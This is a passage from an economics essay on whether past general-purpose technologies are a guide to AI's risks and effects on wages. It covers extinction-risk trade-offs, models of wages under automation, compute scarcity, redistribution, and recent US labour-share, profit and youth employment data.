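Laplace's rule starts by assuming that every level of risk is equally likely. That would have given the domestication of plants, the first technology on the list, a 50 percent chance of destroying the world, which nobody had reason to believe. A more sensible starting assumption would give a lower estimate, but the reassurance would come from that assumption, and the 24 cases would add little to it. It would take 299 cases, none of which destroyed the world, to bring the upper bound on the risk down to 1 percent.

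The calculation also makes the record look stronger than it is, because the cases aren't independent. Railways, iron steamships and factories all grew out of steam power to some extent, and the internet needed computers, which needed electricity. If the 24 cases are equivalent to only ten independent ones, the upper bound rises to 26 percent. Two of the 24, biotechnology and nanotechnology, have not yet had their full effects.

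The cases also aren't alike. Bronze could never have killed everyone, so its clean record isn't evidence about a technology that might. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example of a technology that could, but they aren't on the list because few industries have a use for them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews attempts to learn from the nuclear case and reports the same problem in an extreme form, since there is only one case and its historical record may be biased. Nuclear technology also differs greatly from AI. Governments controlled it from the start, while private companies lead in AI, and software is much harder to count and lock up than uranium.

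Whether any past technology proved fatal also depends on whether we consider humanity as a whole or individual societies. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, lists seven great ruptures, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that new institutions eventually absorbed such shocks. One of the seven is the exchange of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492. The three-masted sailing ship, one of the 24 general-purpose technologies, made that exchange possible. Humanity survived, but in many parts of the Americas perhaps nine in ten people died over the following century and a half, so the ship was fatal to those societies.

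Survivorship can also make a dangerous history look safe. If 1,000 planets each developed 24 technologies, and each technology had a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, about 80 planets would survive. Their inhabitants would all see a history in which no technology had caused extinction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this kind of bias the anthropic shadow in 2010.

Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can learn from their own survival. One side says that survivors were bound to find no extinction in their past, so they can't use its absence to judge how lucky they were. The other side can cite John Leslie's example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty and survives because every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but would still be right to suspect that the squad missed on purpose. On this reasoning, survival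 is evidence that the risks were low. Both sides can agree that survivors can observe disasters that kill a tenth or half of humanity, so the frequency of those disasters is a better guide to the risks than the absence of extinctions.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

If the record can't rule out a risk of several percent, it matters how much risk is worth taking. The economist Charles Jones studies this in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, set out in full in the 2023 working paper, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Judging by what Americans today will pay to avoid small risks of death, they value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. A 1 percent risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so in this model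 another year of AI is worth the risk.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to a year's consumption. Once it is worth ten times as much, they should stop accepting the risk of extinction in exchange for growth. When they reach that point depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. At a value of 1 (logarithmic utility), they stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and they have accepted a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. At a value of 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have accepted a 4 percent chance. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should never start, because the expected loss from a year of risk is equivalent to 12 percent of consumption and the gain is only 10 percent.

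In a fuller model, people face the risk once, when they adopt the technology. These are the highest chances of extinction that Jones finds worth accepting:

| Relative risk aversion | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Same, and death rates halve | Unlimited consumption at once | Same, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
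| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When risk aversion is above 1, money can improve a life only up to a limit, so even unlimited consumption justifies only a small gamble. In the model, the value of a longer life has no such limit. Someone who might live 200 years instead of 100 has a great deal to gain, and both the gain and the possible loss are measured in years of life.

Even if Jones's model is right, the historical record does not settle whether AI's risk is acceptable. If the 3.8 percent estimate from Laplace's rule is treated as the chance of extinction, it is just low enough to accept at a risk aversion of 2, but twice the acceptable maximum at 3. The upper bound of 12 percent is too high at either level of risk aversion, unless AI also halves death rates.

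The model leaves out several things that would change the answer. Everyone in it consumes the average amount, so it assumes premise 2, and a technology that enriched only a minority would justify less risk. It treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though Jones notes that many people feel extinction is worse. It also compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, which leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make it safer. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best if it lowers the risk.

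### A test of whether AI belongs

A better way to choose a reference class is to ask what caused its past outcomes and whether those causes operate in the new case. In philosophy, *The propensity theory* (2007) answers the reference class problem for single events in a similar way, by looking at the causes that produce them. The death rate for smokers applies to a marathon runner who smokes if smoking damages his lungs as it damages other people's.

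The test has to take one part of the record at a time. *AI is (not) the new* (2026) makes a similar point about comparisons with the printing press, which might concern the scale of copying, the loss of authority by old institutions or the speed of change, each with its own lesson. Applied to general-purpose technologies, the test gives something like this:

| Part of the record | Main cause | Does the cause operate for AI? |
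|---|---|---|
| Average income rose | Cheaper output and further inventions | Very probably |
| Change took decades | Firms had to buy equipment, retrain and reorganise | For most firms so far, but much less inside AI companies |
| Wages eventually rose | People stayed better than machines at many old and new tasks | Uncertain, and not under broad cognitive substitution |
| No global catastrophe | Machines had limited reach, and people could switch them off | For ordinary failures, but doubtful for highly capable systems that act on their own |

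Broad cognitive substitution means that machines do most thinking tasks, including newly created ones, as well as people do and more cheaply. In that case, steam and electricity could still be the right comparison for forecasting average income, while the right comparison for forecasting wages could be the replacement of horses by engines.

This risks bringing back the inside view. Kahneman's team could have listed plenty of causes that made it different from slower teams, and people who fear a new machine can always find something new about it. A partial safeguard is to accept only causes that historians identified before the new case came up, or at least without it in mind. The limits of early machines meet this test, because Mokyr and colleagues were already using them in 2015 to explain why the Industrial Revolution had created so much work. The test also counts against some alarming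 claims. Historians don't attribute the slow spread of electricity to its lack of intelligence, so AI's intelligence is not by itself a reason to expect a hospital to reorganise faster.

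## What happens to wages when machines can do most thinking work

When machines took over muscle work, people or their children could often move into work that needed more thought. If machines did most thinking tasks, including new ones, more cheaply than people, most of that work would no longer be available to them.

Earlier machines did much less than this. Steam shovels replaced muscle and spreadsheets replaced arithmetic, but people still decided where to dig and what to calculate. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson think AI differs from earlier machines in how it gets its abilities. Programmers used to have to spell out every step, so computers couldn't do things that people know how to do but can't explain, such as recognising a friend in a baby photograph. AI can learn such things from examples. Autor and Thompson reject the common idea that AI is new because it does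 things only people could do before, since sewing machines did that too.

The effect of computers on office jobs depended on which tasks they took over. Computers took over accounting clerks' simple tasks, such as filing. Over about four decades, the clerks' wages rose 39 percent and their numbers fell 32 percent, because fewer people could do the work that remained. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder tasks of tracking and pricing. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13 percent and their numbers grew 175 percent, because almost anybody could do the remaining work. Both groups still had work that the software couldn't do, whereas AI that could do most thinking work would take over both the simple and the expert thinking tasks.

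### Manual and cognitive work since 1850

Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, measured how past inventions affected different kinds of work. They had a language model list the tasks of each American census occupation in each decade from 1850, about 14 per occupation. They then compared these tasks with patent summaries and counted a task as exposed to a patent if the two were unusually similar in meaning.

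Employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations. When an occupation's average exposure was one standard deviation higher (a fairly large difference), its employment growth over the next decade was 11 to 13 percentage points lower. From 1910 the data are good enough to separate types of task:

| Tasks exposed to new technology | Job growth, 1910–1970 | Job growth, 1960–2020 |
|---|---|---|
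| Manual | Slower | Slower |
| Cognitive | Faster | Slower |
| Interpersonal | No clear link | No clear link |

A calculating machine could help an accountant prepare a balance sheet, while later software could prepare much of it alone. Optimists who cite the growth of office work in the early twentieth century are therefore citing a period when machines mostly helped people think. This had begun to change before chatbots existed. The results for cognitive tasks are less certain than those for manual tasks, and some lose statistical significance when Liu and colleagues add other measures. Another source of uncertainty is that a language model reconstructed the task lists for early decades, though the lists for 1940, 1980 and 2010 match official job descriptions fairly well.

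They also found that an occupation did better if its exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. An automatic telephone exchange did nearly everything an operator did. A program that fills in an economist's expense reports does one small part of the job, and the economist can spend the saved time on research or teaching. Those other tasks also become more valuable, because the work they are combined with now costs less. If a machine gets a little better at every task, the worker competes with it wherever they spend the saved time.

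In a published comment on the paper, the economist Christina Patterson suggests another explanation. The language model tends to split one central task into many. For an operator, it lists plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers as separate tasks, although all are parts of connecting calls. Exposure may therefore look concentrated mainly when a machine takes over minor tasks but not the central one. If Patterson is right, the finding is much less reassuring about AI that does the central part of a job. Neither explanation is very reassuring if AI can do most thinking work, because a lawyer or programmer would then face competition in nearly every task.

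The losses were also larger for older workers. Over ten years, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with about 2 points less employment growth among people who were 16 to 25 at the start, 7 points less among those aged 26 to 45, and 11 less among those aged 46 to 65.

Liu and colleagues forecast that AI will partly reverse the trends of the last century, when technology favoured educated and well-paid workers. They assume that AI can do cognitive tasks that take less than a year to learn, that it can half do those that take one to five years, and that its cost falls 14 percent a year for a decade. Under these assumptions, demand for the most educated occupations falls by 0.65 percent a year relative to the least educated, or about 6 percent over the decade. Relative to demand for workers in production, transport and construction, demand for managers falls by 0.59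 percent a year and demand for clerks and technicians by 0.85 percent.

These forecasts cover relative wages but not whether wages rise or fall overall, so the builder who gains on the manager could still be poorer than before. They also assume that people will still do all the tasks that take more than five years to learn, so they describe a much milder change than machines doing most thinking work.

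### An economy with two kinds of work

A small invented economy shows how the same AI could double everybody's pay or halve it for half of them. Its output depends on cognitive and physical work:

output = √(cognitive work × physical work)

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each of whom can do one unit of either cognitive or physical work. With 50 doing each kind, output is 50 and everyone earns 0.5. AI then begins to supply unlimited cognitive work at a price of 0.25 a unit. Firms respond by using four units of cognitive work for every unit of physical work, which makes each physical worker worth 1.0.

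| | Before AI | Everyone can move to physical work | Nobody can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| Paid for AI | 0 | 100 | 37.5 |
| Pay of a physical worker | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pay of a cognitive worker | 0.5 | – | 0.25 |
| Average pay | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| Labour share | 100% | 50% | 62.5% |

In the last column, average pay rises 25 percent while half the workers lose half their pay. The middle column is better for workers, even though its labour share is lower.

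The outcome in this example depends on how many people can switch to physical work. A young office worker could train as an electrician, while a 58-year-old with a bad back probably couldn't. Each person who switches sees their pay rise from 0.25 to 1.0 without lowering the pay of those already doing physical work, because firms buy more AI to go with the extra workers. In a real economy, the gains would be smaller, since electricians also need vans, tools and buildings to work on.

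If nobody can move, cheaper AI increases both the gains and the losses:

| Price of AI | Physical pay | Cognitive pay | Tax on physical pay to keep cognitive workers at 0.5 | Tax to make everyone's income equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.40 | 16% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 16% | 48% |

The tax that prevents losses first rises, then falls, because physical workers eventually become so rich that a small share of their pay is enough. A tax that shares the gains equally has to keep rising. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find the same two patterns in a fuller model. As output rises, pay falls for people whom AI can replace, grows faster than output for people who build AI, and grows as fast as output for everyone else. Taxes on the builders could leave all three groups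 better off than before AI. But labour makes everything in this model, including the AI, so all income goes to workers of some kind as long as AI firms compete. The model therefore can't show what happens if most income goes to people who own machines.

Now suppose that machines can also do physical work, at the same price of 0.25 a unit. A firm could buy one unit of each kind of work for 0.5 and produce 1.0, so every firm would want more machines than exist and the price couldn't stay at 0.25. A worker would earn whatever firms would pay for a machine to do the same work. The example no longer determines that amount, because it depends on how scarce machines are and on what else they need.

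### Three models of the wage

Economists answer this question differently because they make different assumptions about that scarcity. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) models robots as a separate kind of capital that replaces workers more easily than buildings or ordinary machines do. It assumes that only owners and skilled workers save. Robots make labour abundant, so real wages fall at first. Output keeps growing, and savers invest some of it in the ordinary capital that makes workers more useful, so wages eventually rise, but this "can easily take generations". Because wages fall while output rises in the early years, the labour share must fall then too. This resembles Allen's account of Engels' pause, in which workers also had to wait for savings to catch up with technology.

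In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh divide work into a huge number of tiny tasks and assume that machines master the easier ones first. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can. At the start of their model, machines do 61 percent of the tasks, each worker has 4.6 units of capital, and labour gets 66 percent of income.

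Wages can collapse before machines do everything. Workers lose their advantage over machines once the share of tasks that machines can do exceeds

capital / (capital + labour) = 4.6 / (4.6 + 1) = 82 percent

Beyond that point, the remaining human-only tasks can't keep everyone busy, and some people have to work alongside machines for a machine's pay. On the model's starting values, the wage drops from 1.40 to 0.50, a fall of 64 percent. More capital raises the threshold, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and saving. They simulate four versions of it:

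| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining human tasks are automated each year, for ever | Rise about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | A large share of tasks quickly, with a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

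In both AGI scenarios, the economy ends up growing by 18 percent a year, while the wage stays at 0.50. The labour share keeps falling as capital accumulates, and twenty years of such growth would bring it below 1 percent.

If some tasks always remain out of reach, faster automation is at first good for workers. The model's formulas give these long-run growth rates for wages:

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Wage growth per year |
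|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| Over 18% | None, after a collapse |

These figures assume that people save 56 percent of their income, far more than rich countries save now. With less saving, slower automation would be enough to hurt wages. The numbers are less believable than the general lesson that moderately fast automation could raise wages more than anything before it, while automation only twice as fast could make them collapse. Korinek's overview, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), repeats that wages may fall even if machines never take over everything.

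Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages. He assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work given enough compute (computing power), that the compute needed for each task settles at some fixed amount, and that the total supply grows without limit. A worker then earns the value of the compute needed to replace them. The economy's output becomes

output = value of one unit of compute × (total compute + compute needed to replace all workers)

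This version assumes that machines take over every task. The second term in the brackets stays the same while the first keeps growing, so the labour share approaches zero. But total wages end up no lower than before AI. Restrepo reasons that a group of workers could always produce things the old way. If employers paid them less than they could earn that way, the economy would be wasting their labour, which competition prevents.

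Korinek and Suh's workers could presumably do the same, but their wages collapse because they need ordinary capital to work with, and AI has made it expensive. Before AI, a unit of capital costs about 0.16 a year to rent, and a worker using the old methods earns 1.40. After full automation, the capital costs 0.50 because it can earn that much doing tasks by itself, and a worker using the old methods earns only 0.50. Restrepo leaves ordinary capital out of his model and says that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources. Caselli and Manning's theorem that new technology must raise the average wage also assumes that capital doesn't become more expensive.

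| | Main assumption | Wage path | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | Robots replace workers, but ordinary capital still helps them | Falls, then rises, perhaps after generations | Falls while wages fall |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses | Falls towards zero |
| Restrepo | Compute can do all work, and only compute and labour are scarce | Uneven across workers, with the total no lower than before AI | Falls towards zero |

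Each of these models assumes the technology and works out the consequences, so none is a forecast. In all of them, once machines can do everything, workers stop getting a steady share of growth. Average income could then grow a hundredfold while the average wage stayed the same.

### Comparative advantage and scarce computing power

Comparative advantage may well leave people useful work, as Mokyr and colleagues argued, but the cost of compute limits what that work pays. Suppose a person can write one legal brief or design one garden in a day, and an AI needs 50 units of compute for the brief and 200 for the garden. At $1 a unit, the AI's brief costs $50 and its garden costs $200, so the person earns more by designing gardens and can charge up to $200 a day. If compute falls to 10 cents a unit, designing gardens still pays better than writing briefs, but the person can charge only up to $20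 a day.

The $20 may buy more than it seems, because cheap compute would also lower the prices of many things the designer buys. This is why real wages don't fall to zero in Restrepo's model. If every task came to need half as much compute, replacing a worker would take half as much compute, but each unit of compute would also produce twice as much, so the real wage would stay the same. Real wages would fall if AI improved fastest at the tasks where people had been hardest to replace. They would also fall for anyone who spends most of their money on things AI doesn't make cheaper, such as rent in a crowded city.

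Restrepo also argues that if AI came to produce far more than people, the two would not simply specialise in different work. In trade, a small country may specialise completely, but a huge partner often has to make both goods, and its costs then set the price of both. In the same way, AI would keep doing any work that growth depends on, including whatever people were relatively best at.

Scarce compute protects workers in the meantime, because its owners won't use it to replace a receptionist if they can earn more by using it to design drugs. By Restrepo's figures, this could matter for years. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those numbers, the world's computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Matching all 8 billion human brains would require 80,000 to 8 million times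 as much capacity, which would take 16 to 23 years if capacity doubled every year.

This is only a rough guide. An AI may need far less compute than a brain to do a particular job, just as a pocket calculator does arithmetic with almost none. Wages in one occupation, such as translation, could also collapse long before computers matched everyone's brains, because there are only a limited number of workers in it to replace.

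Which resource is scarce also affects how suddenly workers lose income. If compute is the limit, firms automate each kind of work gradually as compute becomes available, workers move into other tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and the limit is knowing how to automate a job, a breakthrough can wipe out a skill's value almost at once. Restrepo expects that to produce sudden losses for some people and large temporary gains for those whose work AI can't do yet. A compute shortage would give workers more time to adjust, which is a reason for people worried about displacement to prefer it.

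Monopoly could also slow the change. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a single AI producer charges more and sells less than competing producers would, so fewer people lose their work and the pay of replaceable workers falls less. But total output is lower.

### Physical work and scarce resources

When machines can do most thinking work, people still do the physical work, at least at first. In the two-task economy, this is very good for physical workers. If thinking became almost free, a builder with AI help might put up far more houses, and builders' work would be worth more. Liu and colleagues similarly expect demand to shift towards production, transport and construction.

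This protection lasts only as long as robots work poorly or are expensive. In another comment on the paper, William Kerr points out that companies are investing heavily in combining AI with robotics, and says that, given this, "all bets are off" about which occupations are most at risk. AI that can do most thinking work would probably speed up robot design too. Still, physical machines take time to build and test, and they can fail for commercial reasons. A restaurant called Kernel opened in New York in 2024 with a robot arm and a plan to run on three staff instead of ten or more, but it did not succeed.

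A shortage of skilled workers helps those workers, but a shortage of land, minerals or energy helps whoever owns them and can hurt workers. Korinek and Suh add such a scarce resource to their mildest scenario, in which machines never master every task, and give its owners 10 percent of income. The scarce resource slows the growth of capital, which can no longer keep up with automation. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than the machines that could replace them.

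Suppose machines can do everything a worker can, owners of the scarce resource get 10 percent of income, and enough machines arrive to increase the total supply of work tenfold. Wages are multiplied by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, so they fall 21 percent. The resource owners' income is multiplied by 7.9. If workers started with 90 units of income and owners with 10, workers would end up with 71 and owners with 79. Their combined income would be about 50 percent higher, not counting what the machines earn. If each family owned an equal share of the land and minerals, all of them would be better off despite the lower wage.

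### Work that customers want a person to do

Liu and colleagues found no clear link between how exposed interpersonal tasks were to technology and later job losses, which offers a little support for the idea that people will still want a human nurse or priest. But until recently no machine could hold a conversation, so we can't learn much from those data about machines that can.

Even a small demand of this kind could keep wages up, provided it was firm. Say output is 100 and total wages are 60. AI then raises output to 1,000, and people spend 10 percent of their income on work that they insist a person must do. Workers earn 100 from it, so average pay rises by two-thirds even though the labour share falls from 60 percent to 10. Such demand is probably the best reason to expect wages to rise after AI can do everything, because it lets wages grow along with output.

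Restrepo doubts that the preference is so firm. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. If customers would accept a machine once it was good enough or cheap enough, the cost of that machine limits what a person can charge. The limit would probably be low for tax advice but might be very high for hospitality or live music, which he thinks people could continue to provide indefinitely.

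Some of the demand for human work could come from law instead of taste. Korinek and Suh call work that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", with judges and priests as examples, and find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when full automation is possible. A society could go further and slow automation, which might help workers a great deal, but the lost output would grow every year.

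Even in the hopeful version, the money might not spread widely. Millions of former office workers would compete for the same kinds of job, and many of them would not be good at nursing or music. Customers might also want one famous singer much more than a thousand ordinary ones. People who earn a living by serving others could buy machine-made goods very cheaply, but they would still pay about an hour's wages for an hour of someone else's time.

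### Who owns the machines

A fall in wages makes people poorer only if nothing replaces the lost income. Korinek and Suh's model has a single household that owns all the capital and does all the work, so it is better off even when its wage collapses. Real households differ enormously in what they own. Using the model's starting values, and assuming full automation with the same amount of capital, their incomes would change as follows:

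| Household's capital | Income before | Income after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 0.50 | −64% |
| 18% of the average | 1.54 | 0.91 | −40% |
| 58% of the average | 1.83 | 1.83 | 0% |
| The average | 2.14 | 2.80 | +31% |
| Five times the average | 5.07 | 12.0 | +137% |

The second row roughly represents a middle American family. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, median family net worth was $192,900 and the mean was about $1.06 million, so the median family had about 18 percent of the mean. Much of its wealth was in its home, which would earn nothing from AI unless house prices or rents rose. In this calculation, most families would lose even though average income would rise by nearly a third.

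The owners of capital could easily afford to compensate the workers whose wages fall. A tax of 39 percent on capital income, paid out equally to all workers, would bring everyone's wage plus transfer back to 1.40 and still leave owners with nearly twice what they had before AI. Once capital had grown tenfold, a tax of 4 percent would be enough. These rates would work only if owners didn't move their capital abroad or save much less because of the tax. Otherwise, the rates would have to be higher and growth would be slower, but the initial surplus is large enough to compensate workers even if a good deal of it were wasted.

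Restrepo suggests either paying a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the income from it. Public ownership would give people a claim on that income before it reached private owners, and a later government might find this claim harder to take away than a yearly payment. Public ownership might also be harder to set up, since companies have already built the data centres. If a monopoly sold the AI, a government could tax its profits, but Jackson and Kanik find that in the early stages those profits would be too small to compensate the workers the AI replaced.

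Either policy needs a government that is willing and able to act. Autor and Thompson worry that democracy could become less stable if most adults no longer had much earning power. Paying compensation would be harder for a country whose call centres and software firms lost their customers to foreign AI, because its tax revenue would fall just when it needed the money, and it couldn't tax the data centres abroad that ran the AI.

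People would also gain or lose things other than income. A poorer worker with an excellent AI doctor might live longer than a richer one does today, and someone with a decent transfer payment might prefer not to work. Restrepo's title refers to a different loss, that of being needed. He writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the economy he describes nobody would miss them. Plenty of retired people live well without being needed by an employer, though most had a career first.

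## Signs that would show whether AI is repeating the past

Economic models describe what AI could do to wages, so data are needed to find out which effects are occurring. On 14 May 2026, The Economist argued that mass unemployment caused by AI would be unprecedented, and named four signs of a break with the past: growth in output per person above about 2.5 percent a year in the leading economy, weak wages, rising profits, and job losses across many industries. Whether new work appears for people and whether those who lose their jobs find others as good are also worth tracking, because earlier recoveries depended on both.

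| Sign | Historical benchmark | Latest American reading |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person | Long-run growth of at most about 2.5% a year | About 2% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 |
| Wages | In Britain, 1790–1830, purchasing power rose 5% and output per worker 20% | Real hourly pay up 0.7% over the year, output per hour up 2.4% |
| Profits | Half their present share of GDP, on average | About 13.5% of GDP |
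| Job losses | No technology has caused permanent unemployment across a whole economy | Unemployment of 4.0% in November 2026 |
| New work | About 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940 | Too early to measure |
| Re-employment | Long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost jobs in the 1980s earned about 25% less | Too early to measure |

Weak wages and rising profits are ambiguous signs, because early industrial Britain had both. If both appeared now, AI might be repeating the worst part of the past rather than breaking from it. Very fast growth, or job losses in many industries at once, would have much less precedent.

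### Output per person

The ceiling comes from Gordon (2012). *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* tracks output per person since 1300 in the leading economy, which was Britain until 1906 and the United States afterwards. Gordon found virtually no growth before 1750. Growth then sped up, peaked in the mid-twentieth century and slowed again. Gordon estimates that American output per person grew by an average of 1.9 percent a year between 1860 and 2007. Income doubles in about 37 years at that rate, and in 28 years at 2.5 percent.

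A critic in the Breakthrough Institute's *Is Economic Growth Coming to an End?* objects that this history reveals essentially nothing about how fast economies could grow in future. That is a fair objection to Gordon's forecast of slower growth, but the benchmark is still useful, because decades of growth well above 2.5 percent would be new even if nothing had ever prevented it.

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026). That rate would easily exceed the ceiling if it lasted. But *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports an estimate of 2.9 percent for the following quarter. Growth over a full year also looks more ordinary. *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) puts the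 annual rise in nonfarm business output at 2.6 percent, or about 2 percent per person if the population is growing by perhaps half a percent.

Confirming a break from past growth would take a long time. Annual growth in American output per person often differs from its average by about two percentage points. If each year were independent of the last, a ten-year average would still have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so even a decade at 3.5 percent would suggest a break but not confirm it. Investment was the main reason growth sped up in the third quarter, and spending on a data centre counts as output before anyone knows whether the centre was worth building.

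### Pay and profits

Hourly pay rose 4.2 percent over the year to the third quarter, but prices rose about 3.5 percent, so real pay rose 0.7 percent. Output per hour grew 1.7 points faster than real pay. In Crafts's figures for 1790–1830, the gap between growth in output and growth in purchasing power averaged only about a third of a point a year. But a single year is a poor comparison with a forty-year average, because a burst of inflation or a good year for pay can open or close a gap of 1.7 points.

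The fall in labour's share of income is harder to dismiss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 52.7 percent of business output outside farming, the lowest since its figures began in 1947. Employees' pay was 49.6 percent of national income in the third quarter. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) describes this as the smallest share in nearly a century. This second measure is lower partly because it leaves out self-employed people's labour income.

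Profits have moved the other way. In *Corporate profits just hit roughly 13.5% of GDP, twice the historic average*, Tully (2026) argues that they are unlikely to keep rising from such a high level. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) calculates that they grew 23 percent in a year when GDP grew 6 percent, before adjusting for inflation.

Most of the shift in income from workers to owners since 2000 came too early for AI to explain it. After-tax profits rose from 5.8 percent of GDP in 2000 to 12.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026). They had already reached 10.7 percent by the end of 2024, so about three-quarters of the rise came before 2025. Baker also finds that profits since 2019 have grown by 303 percent in computers and electronics and by 590 percent in fossil fuels, an industry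 whose gains AI doesn't explain. The economist Mark Zandi, quoted in EconoTimes, attributes the rise in profits to weaker unions, dominant companies, tariffs, lower corporate taxes and lower interest costs.

Productivity growth is also close to normal. Output per hour has grown 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 2.2 percent since 1947. The economist Gregory Daco says the recent improvement predates AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). AI may be adding to that earlier trend, but we can't tell by how much from these totals. We would have better evidence of AI's effect if the labour share fell fastest in the industries that use AI most, after researchers had allowed for tariffs, taxes and competition.

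### Job losses across many industries

Past machines usually ruined one trade or a few related ones at a time, so the breadth of job losses matters as much as their number. So far the losses have not been broad. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although HRD America reports that payrolls fell by 6,000 that month. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. If total layoffs over that period had matched the 2011 pace of 9 million a quarter, fewer than two in every thousand would have been blamed on AI.

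The layoff count could be too high or too low. A company that hired too many people may blame AI for its layoffs because that makes it look better, while another may replace workers with AI and not say so. The count also leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire.

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through long-running panels sponsored by central banks. About 69 percent of the firms used AI. More than 90 percent said it had not affected their employment over the past three years, and 89 percent said it had not affected their sales per employee.

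The executives expected more from the next three years:

| Average expected effect of AI over three years | All four countries | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +1.4% | +2.3% | +1.9% |
| Employment | −0.7% | −1.2% | −1.4% |

British firms expected job cuts in every sector, with the largest in shops, wholesale, hotels and restaurants. That breadth matches The Economist's sign, but the cuts are tiny. The expected fall of 1.4 percent over three years is far slower than the rate at which workers ordinarily retire, and the firms expecting cuts said about two-thirds would come from hiring fewer people.

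These executives' forecasts deserve attention because, in earlier surveys, they predicted their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead fairly accurately. But nobody has yet tested their three-year forecasts about AI. The survey also can't include firms that don't exist yet, or jobs that cheaper goods might create elsewhere. American employees answering the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

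### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that something has changed comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a company that runs payroll for other firms. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

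Total employment at these firms rose about 6 percent after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and even the most exposed occupations grew about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

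This gap arose because firms hired fewer young people. Departures fell in both exposed and unexposed jobs, and base pay hardly differed between them. The gap was largest where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how people used AI from conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, and found that young workers' employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in such use. Where people used AI more as an assistant, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

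Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused them. They test several other explanations:

| Rival cause | Why it might explain the gap | What the test found |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Rates began rising in March 2022, just before ChatGPT, and dearer borrowing discourages hiring | Allowing for it barely changes the estimate, from −17.9 to −17.8 points |
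| Over-hiring by technology firms | Firms that grew too fast in the pandemic later stopped recruiting | The gap remains without technology firms or computer occupations |
| Remote work | Beginners are harder to train at a distance | The gap shrinks slightly, to about 15–17 points |
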